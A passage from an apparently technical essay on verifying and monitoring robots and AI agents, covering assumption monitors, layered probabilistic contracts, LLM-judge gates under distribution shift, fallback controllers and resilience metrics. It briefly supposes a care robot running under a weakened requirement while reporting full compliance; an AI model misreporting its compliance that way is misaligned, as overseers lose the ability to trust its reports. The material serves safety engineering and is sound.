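The set Δ is often infinite, since the user could grip the arm any number of times. The tool therefore groups deviations by where the user leaves the expected sequence and which unexpected action comes first, and shows the shortest example from each group. For the radiation machine, Zhang and colleagues compared the original design with one that blocks firing until the mode switch is complete. In under a second, the tool found three groups of operator deviations that only the new design tolerates, including the fatal correction from X-ray to electron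 beam. It found none that only the original design tolerates.

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) represents deviations as extra transitions in the model of the environment. The result is a collection of largest safe sets of deviations, since two deviations may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. In the paper's model, the Therac-25 stays safe if a nurse keeps pressing Enter or the up arrow after choosing a mode. It is still strictly less robust than the model of the related Therac-20, and the difference exposes the Therac-25's software bug. With the bug fixed, the two models are equally robust.

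A design can also look robust because the property is weak. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that a naive network protocol, which assumes a perfect connection, tolerated corrupted messages. Their property required only that inputs and outputs alternate, so it didn't matter whether the right message arrived.

As in any model check, the deviations are also limited to events in the model. If a model of the Cruise car had no state for "person under the car", the computed set of deviations would not show that the state was missing.

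### Can anyone model people well enough?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes building AI systems with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Critics answer that nobody can model people and open surroundings well enough for this to work.

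*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* supports the objection, though it is not a reply to the proposal. It argues that robots of one type can share a model, but that there is no model of a "typical" human, and even choosing the parameters that describe how people vary seems impossible. People also gain or lose abilities over months, and they adapt to the robot as it adapts to them, so using the robot can itself make the model wrong.

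One reply is that a world model only has to include what people will do among the behaviors it allows, without predicting which one they will choose. For example, motion checkers that assume a top speed for people need no theory of why people move, although a person who falls can exceed that speed.

Some properties also need only a crude model of a person. The same article on human-robot interaction gives the example of driver-assistance systems that suggest a break when the driver stares or hardly moves their eyes, both signs of sleepiness in everyone. It also defends formal models in general, because they force engineers to state their assumptions. Engineers can then design the system to degrade gracefully when an assumption fails.

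These replies work best when harm depends on a few measurable quantities. A robot arm can't strike somebody without closing the distance between them, so limits on distance and speed cover every possible collision. No comparable quantity exists for an assistant that pressures a customer into accepting a gift card. For properties like that, the critics seem right at present. Physical safety is more promising, although the Cruise accident shows that engineers can overlook a route to harm there too.

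### Contracts in layers

In a position paper from May, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) accept that guarantees for language-model agents will be probabilistic and propose dividing them up. They argue that no single check can make such an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver sends a care robot to Rooms 12, 15 and 18 to check on the residents and bring water if needed, without disturbing anyone's rest.

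- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, enters during rest hours or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
- The operational layer checks whether the current surroundings are ones in which the robot has been certified to act. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
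- The functional layer checks the robot's motion continuously.

Each layer has a contract, which states that if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with some probability. The user layer's guarantee establishes the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee establishes that of the functional layer. If U, O and F mean that the three guarantees hold, then

> P(U and O and F) = P(U) · P(O | U) · P(F | U and O)

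If engineers know only the separate probabilities, they can still use the lower bound

> P(U and O and F) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2

If three guarantees hold with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.995, all three hold together at least 96.5 per cent of the time, regardless of how their failures are related. If each holds with a probability of only 0.6, the same calculation gives a negative lower bound, which is useless.

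The argument about timing shows that checks have to happen at several times, since no check of the plan at noon can take account of a procedure that begins in Room 15 at one o'clock. But it doesn't show that three separate components have to make those checks. Bensalem and colleagues reply that a single component that made them all would be recreating the three stages internally. That makes their claim hard to refute, but weaker than the title suggests. They also cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent for safety, and acknowledge that such results are consistent with their argument but don't prove it.

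The most useful part of the proposal is the operational layer, because it checks some of the assumptions that other guarantees depend on. But it can only check them against its own estimate of the surroundings. A layer that relied on the Cruise car's tracking would have placed the pedestrian beside the car and approved the pullover. The pullover was itself an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, which is one of the responses Bensalem and colleagues list for when the layer decides that conditions are no longer acceptable.

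They also leave open how to estimate the probabilities from runs that are not independent, how contracts should degrade as conditions drift, and how to extend the method to several agents. The first two affect P(not A) directly. A probability measured in a care home in spring may not apply there in winter, when the corridors are darker and the residents are frailer.

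## Detecting a broken assumption and recovering

Engineers can only estimate in advance how often an assumption will fail, but a running agent can sometimes check whether it holds. An assumption monitor checks the conditions a proof depends on, such as brake strength, whereas an ordinary runtime monitor checks whether the agent follows its rules. A robot with weak brakes breaks no rule until it fails to stop, so an assumption monitor can warn of the problem while there is still time to act.

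### What an assumption monitor can observe

A robot can check some assumptions directly. It can compare each braking distance with the one in its model, read the light level in a corridor or place a test call to the emergency line. Other assumptions need indirect evidence. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes monitors for three kinds of assumption: that the system starts in a state from which it can stay safe, that it moves as its equations predict, and that its sensor errors stay within known limits. One monitor tests whether the equations could have produced the last few sensor readings, given noise within the permitted limits.

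Assumptions about the future are harder to monitor. A user who has walked slowly all morning may still fall, exceeding the assumed top speed, and the monitor can detect this only once it happens. By then the robot may be too close. No sensor can detect that the engineers left an event out of the model, or that the user's recorded "yes" was not what she wanted. The absence of an alarm is therefore evidence only about the assumptions the monitor covers.

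An assumption also has to allow for ordinary variation. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that if a proof required noise-free sensors, its monitor would almost always reject the model.

### Combining several monitors

Each monitor outputs a confidence, which estimates the probability that its assumption holds. The monitor is well calibrated if the assumption holds on about 80 per cent of the occasions when the confidence is 0.8. Suppose the combined confidence m overstates the probability that all the assumptions hold by at most e. Because the proof guarantees safety whenever they hold,

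> P(safe | m) ≥ P(all assumptions hold | m) ≥ m − e

How to combine the confidences depends on the proof. If it needs every assumption, the simplest method is to multiply them, which treats them as independent. If it needs only one of two sensors to work, the formula is 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂). With two confidences of 0.9, the true probabilities depend on how the failures overlap:

| Failures | Both assumptions hold | At least one holds |
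|---|---|---|
| Always occur together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Are independent | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Never occur together | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Ruchkin and colleagues say that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. That is right for the last column, where a shared cause lowers the true figure from 0.99 to 0.90. But when the proof needs both assumptions, a shared cause raises the true figure to 0.90, so the product, 0.81, is overly conservative.

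Averaging confidences is a poor method when the guarantee depends on every assumption. With confidences of 0.95 and 0.1, the guarantee almost certainly doesn't apply, yet the average is 0.525, compared with a product of 0.095.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested their monitors on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. In some of its 194 runs a fin jammed, which broke the assumption about how the vehicle moves. They also tested a simulated car that had to build up speed to climb a hill. The scores below give the chance that a monitor assigns a higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5:

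| Monitor | Underwater vehicle | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state or current position | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Motion matches the equations | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Product of the two | 0.82 | 0.78 |

For the vehicle, the product was barely better than the position monitor alone. A method that learned from joint records of both monitors reached 0.92, but engineers have to collect those records. In its worst confidence range, the product also overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points on average in both systems. Squaring the product removed this overconfidence for the vehicle but not for the car, and it made the confidence less accurate overall.

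When the assumptions failed in these systems, the vehicle stayed safe only 6 per cent of the time and the car 18 per cent. In a home, by contrast, many broken assumptions are harmless. If only one in 50 leads to a violation, 49 out of 50 alarms that correctly report a broken assumption will not be followed by a violation.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose the assumptions fail on one day in 100, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of failures but also raises an alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary days. In 100 days it raises about six alarms, only one of them real, and a carer who has dismissed the other five may dismiss the real one too.

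### Noticing that a person doesn't fit the model

A robot that plans around a walking person needs some idea of where she is going. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed a forecast that becomes less certain when she does something the model did not predict. Their robot, a small quadcopter, assumes that she is taking a direct route to a known goal g. It scores each possible step u from her position x by the length of the step and the distance that would remain:

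> Q(x, u) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖

The probability of the step is then

> P(u | x, β) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σᵥ exp(βQ(x, v))

If β is zero, all steps are equally likely. The larger β is, the more probability the model gives to steps straight toward the goal. Researchers usually call β a measure of the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as confidence in the model. Somebody who walks around spilt coffee is behaving rationally, even if the robot doesn't know about the spill.

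The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of several values of β. After observing a step, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

> new b(β) = P(u | x, β) b(β) / Σᵧ P(u | x, γ) b(γ)

Suppose a user is five metres from her goal and can move one metre ahead, back, left or right. The robot considers only β = 3 and β = 0, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. A step to the left has probability 0.034 if β = 3 and 0.25 if β = 0. If she takes that step, the probability of β = 3 becomes

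> 0.034 × 0.98 / (0.034 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.02) = 0.87

A second step to the left reduces it much further, and the forecast spreads out:

| Observed so far | Probability that β = 3 | Next step is straight ahead | Next step is straight back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 92% | 0.7% |
| One step left | 0.87 | 83% | 3.5% |
| Two steps left | 0.36 | 47% | 16% |

The quadcopter's planner rejects any position where the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 1 per cent. In this example, it could plan to fly through the spot a metre behind her until she took her first step to the left. The real system uses about ten values of β. It also gradually discounts old observations, so confidence can recover when a person becomes predictable again.

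Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive forecast with two that fixed β at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed similarly. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the quadcopter didn't know about, it almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner with the adaptive forecast, but came closer to the person with either fixed one. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, the distances were similar, but the quadcopter was several seconds faster with the adaptive forecast.

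The recorded people could not react to the quadcopter, and the model also assumes they don't. A motion-capture system measured their positions about 235 times a second, probably far more precisely than a home robot could. The results therefore support the method of updating the forecast more than they support any particular collision rate.

The 1 per cent limit is also weaker than it sounds, because the planner uses the highest collision probability at any single moment as its estimate for the whole trip. If the probability is 0.9 per cent at each of ten moments, the trip passes, although the total risk could be as high as 9 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. The forecast can widen only to cover behaviour that the model includes. Even with β = 0, a model of someone who stands still or walks at about 1 m/s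 assigns zero probability to her running or falling.

### Guarantees when the data change

Statistical guarantees depend on the calibration data resembling the cases the agent meets later. If attackers change their wording, for example, the conformal threshold for a gate's judge may no longer limit the miss rate as intended. Ruchkin and colleagues calibrated and tested their monitors on random halves of the same data, so their results don't show how well the monitors would work after such a change.

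Distributionally robust methods replace the assumption of no change with a limit on how much can change. Let P be the distribution of the calibration cases, Q the distribution in use, and E the event that the gate misses a violation. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is at most ε, then

> Q(E) ≤ P(E) + ε

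To keep the miss rate below 5 per cent with ε = 0.03, engineers must calibrate for 2 per cent. For a single proposal, this raises the minimum number of example violations from 19 to 49. If ε reaches 0.05, no allowance is left for the judge's own errors, so the gate must block everything.

Engineers can instead assume that no kind of case becomes more than κ times as common as before. The bound is then

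> Q(E) ≤ κP(E)

With κ = 3, calibration has to target a third of 5 per cent, which takes at least 59 examples. This version cannot cover a kind of attack absent from the calibration data, because no finite κ is large enough. The total variation bound can cover such attacks if they make up only a small share of cases.

Engineers cannot estimate ε or κ from the calibration data, because both describe what happens after calibration. They need fresh cases from actual use, and comparing the inputs alone is not enough. After a stroke, a user might say "yes" when she means "no", though her recordings could sound the same as before. Somebody has to find out what a sample of her answers meant. If the sample represents current use, about 60 violations without a miss would support an upper bound of 5 per cent on the miss rate, with 95 per cent confidence.

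### Switching to something simpler

An alarm helps only if the agent has something safer to do. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, verified one can take over. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the specification. The complex controller may continue for another decision period T only if

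> every state reachable within T ∈ R

The verified stopping manoeuvres used for robot arms and cars follow the same principle. For a software assistant, the simple controller might answer questions from fixed text without changing any account. Engineers must compute R correctly and switch to the simple controller before the agent leaves R, but they don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, which could be a neural network.

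R depends on assumptions too, and the alarm may mean that one of them has failed. The robot arm that needed 1.05 m to stop safely needed 1.68 m when its brakes were half as strong. If a monitor detects the weak brakes when the user is 1.2 m away, switching to a controller that brakes no longer guarantees that the arm will stop before contact. A fallback for weak brakes needs a proof that accounts for them, for example by requiring the arm to stay at least 1.68 m from the user even before a fault is detected. The Cruise car's pullover relied on the same wrong estimate of the pedestrian's position that had triggered the maneuver.

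Suppose the assumptions fail on one day in 100, the monitor detects 95 per cent of the failures in time, and the fallback then works 99 per cent of the time. The daily probability of an unhandled failure is

> 0.01 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0006

If half the failures also disable the fallback, the figure rises to about 0.005, and a better detector would hardly lower it.

A milder response is to reduce what the agent may do. Bensalem and colleagues propose an "autonomy envelope", which sets the agent's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may run before the next check. In a dim corridor, a robot might continue at half speed but stop carrying hot drinks. Restricting an agent is safe only if the remaining actions let it meet its requirements. An assistant that loses every messaging tool, for instance, can no longer warn anyone.

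### Stopping, asking and handing over

Stopping a software agent, like stopping a robot or a car, is safe only if the agent can stay stopped without causing or prolonging harm. An assistant that is changing a train ticket might cancel the old one, lose confidence in its instructions and stop before buying the new one, leaving the customer without a ticket. Engineers can avoid this by making the two steps a single transaction or by allowing a stop only before the first step or after the second.

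Asking the person is safe if the agent can wait for an answer, she can give one, and the agent has a safe default if she doesn't. Her answer must also come through a channel that still works. If a robot's speech recogniser may be failing, asking her to confirm aloud relies on the same recogniser, so a large button on the robot's tablet would be better. When she walks somewhere unexpected, "Shall I wait here?" is more useful than asking where she is going, because the robot can act on either answer.

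Handing over to a human operator takes time. If the agent needs the operator to prevent harm, the delays must satisfy

> detection + connection + understanding + action ≤ time available

Suppose these take 1, 3, 8 and 1 seconds, or 13 seconds in total. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 6.5 m in that time, so it cannot rely on an operator to prevent a collision with somebody two metres away. It has to reach a state it can safely hold by itself, and then call the operator. The Cruise accident showed that even an operator who connects within seconds can be too late.

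Connecting to an operator may also take longest when the agent most needs help. One operator can look after 20 robots if their problems are unrelated, but a network fault or a bad software update could make all 20 call at once. If each call takes two minutes, the last user waits 38 minutes. Engineers have to test the holding state against the longest queue as well as the average one.

### Changing the requirement

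If an agent cannot meet every requirement in the new conditions, it can temporarily replace one with a weaker version, which allows every trace that the original allowed and some others. For example, a robot that normally has to bring water within 10 minutes might have 20 minutes while the corridor lights are out, so that it can drive slowly. This is reasonable because the delay does little harm and the lower speed protects people in the corridor. It would not be reasonable to halve the separation distance to keep the 10-minute limit.

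The people affected should agree on such exceptions in advance, including when each one ends. The agent should record each time it uses one. Otherwise a robot could spend half the year under the weaker requirement and still report full compliance.

If the rules themselves are wrong, their owners can load revised ones, and SLEEC@run.time lets them do this while the robot is working. They first need to check the new rules for conflicts and decide what happens to obligations already in force. Suppose a user refuses help after a fall, and the original rule then forbids the robot from making a call for four minutes. Two minutes later, the robot receives a revised rule that shortens the ban to one minute. If the new rule applies immediately, the robot may call at once, although the user might reasonably expect two more minutes. If the old ban continues, the correction comes too late for this fall.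 Waiting to load the new rules until no countdown is running avoids this problem, but it prolongs any harm the old rule is causing.

### Measuring recovery

Whichever response the agent uses, a test of resilience has to establish how quickly it recovers and whether the recovery lasts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, express both in signal temporal logic. For a condition φ, a recovery deadline α and a required duration β, their formula is

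> R(φ) = ¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ

U means "until" and G means "always" within the stated period. The formula requires φ to become true within α and then stay true for at least β. If recovery takes r and lasts for d, the score is the pair

> (α − r, d − β)

A positive number shows by how much the system beat the requirement, and a negative number shows by how much it missed.

Suppose a care robot's emergency line has to come back within three minutes of a failure and then work for at least five. A 20-minute record shows the following:

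| Minutes | Emergency line |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Down |
| 2 to 8 | Working |
| 8 to 12 | Down |
| 12 to 20 | Working |

The failure at minute 0 lasts two minutes, and the line then works for six, so its score is (3 − 2, 6 − 5) = (1, 1). The failure at minute 8 lasts four minutes, and the line then works for the remaining eight. Its score is (−1, 3) because the line came back a minute late but then worked three minutes longer than required.

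Neither pair is better on both numbers, but Chen and colleagues rank (1, 1) higher because it meets both requirements. They compare the signs of the numbers before their sizes, so staying recovered for longer cannot make up for recovering too late. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses the same ranking to choose between control strategies.

The formula counts only the first recovery after a failure. If the line came back at minute 1, dropped at minute 2 and worked continuously from minute 3, a looser test would pass it because a lasting recovery began within three minutes. Chen and colleagues' score would be (2, −4) because the first recovery lasted only one minute. That short-lived connection matters to a user who needs to make a call.

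Engineers have to choose carefully where to apply the score. At minute 7 in the table, the line is working but is about to fail, so the score is (3, −4) even though no recovery is under way. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' simulated delivery drone stayed below its height limit for the whole 130-second flight, but its worst score was (4, −4) because no time remained at the last moment of the record to show durability. Scoring only from the start of each failure avoids most of these misleading results, though the score will still understate how long a recovery lasted if the record ends soon after it.

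The drone also had to stay 1.5 m from buildings, and it repeatedly came closer as its load made it spiral upwards. With α and β both set to four seconds, its slowest recovery took 4.25 seconds, after which it kept its distance for 9.8 seconds. This score is useful for a drone near a wall, but a robot that spent four seconds too close to a person's face could injure them before it recovered. The score also doesn't measure how serious the violation was. Resilience is a suitable requirement for conditions that people can tolerate losing briefly, such as a phone connection, but it is a poor substitute for a safety property.

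Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, measure recovery in distance instead of time. For a robot that loses its wireless signal, the measures would be how far it has to travel to regain the signal and how much farther it can then travel before losing it again.

### Calculating recovery in advance

A recorded trace shows how an agent recovered on one occasion. With a probabilistic model, engineers can calculate how likely it is to recover before they deploy it. Suppose a broken emergency line comes back each minute with probability 0.6, and a working line fails each minute with probability 0.02. The probability that the line returns within three minutes and then works for five is

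> (1 − 0.4³) × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.86

The exponent is 4 because the line is already working in the first of the five minutes.

Mahala, Kafalı and colleagues, in *A normative approach for resilient multiagent systems*, extend this kind of calculation to groups of agents that may break their norms. Their framework, ReNo, takes two kinds of norm. A commitment obliges one agent to bring something about for another, and a prohibition obliges it not to. ReNo also takes a list of each agent's possible actions. An agent is more likely to choose actions that comply with its norms, but it remains free to violate them. ReNo translates all this into a model for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, and tests requirements of the form

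> undesirable state → P≥p [F≤k desirable state]

Whenever the system enters an undesirable state, it must reach a desirable one within k steps with probability at least p. PRISM calculates the lowest probability over all the undesirable states, so the result is zero if the system cannot recover from one of them. This form sets a deadline for recovery but, unlike Chen and colleagues' formula, does not require the recovery to last for a set time, so a system that recovered for a single step would pass.

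In the example, two companies make protective equipment for a hospital under limits on pollution. One requirement was to produce at least 200 units within six steps while keeping pollution at or below 70 parts per million, with probability at least 0.75. ReNo calculated a probability of 0.69, and allowing ten steps raised it only to 0.73. When the designers doubled one company's commitment from 100 units to 200, the probability reached 0.77 within eight steps. Doubling both companies' commitments met the original requirement. Mahala and colleagues use results like these to help stakeholders decide whether to change the norms, give the agents new actions or accept a weaker requirement.

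The probabilities of the actions' outcomes are randomly generated, so the figures illustrate the method and don't describe any real factory. To use ReNo for a care home, engineers would need records of how often nurses answer an alert, how often residents agree to move and how long each takes. The calculation would also have to account for bad days, because a nurse who answers 95 per cent of alerts on a quiet afternoon may answer far fewer during a power cut, when every robot on the ward is trying to recover at once.
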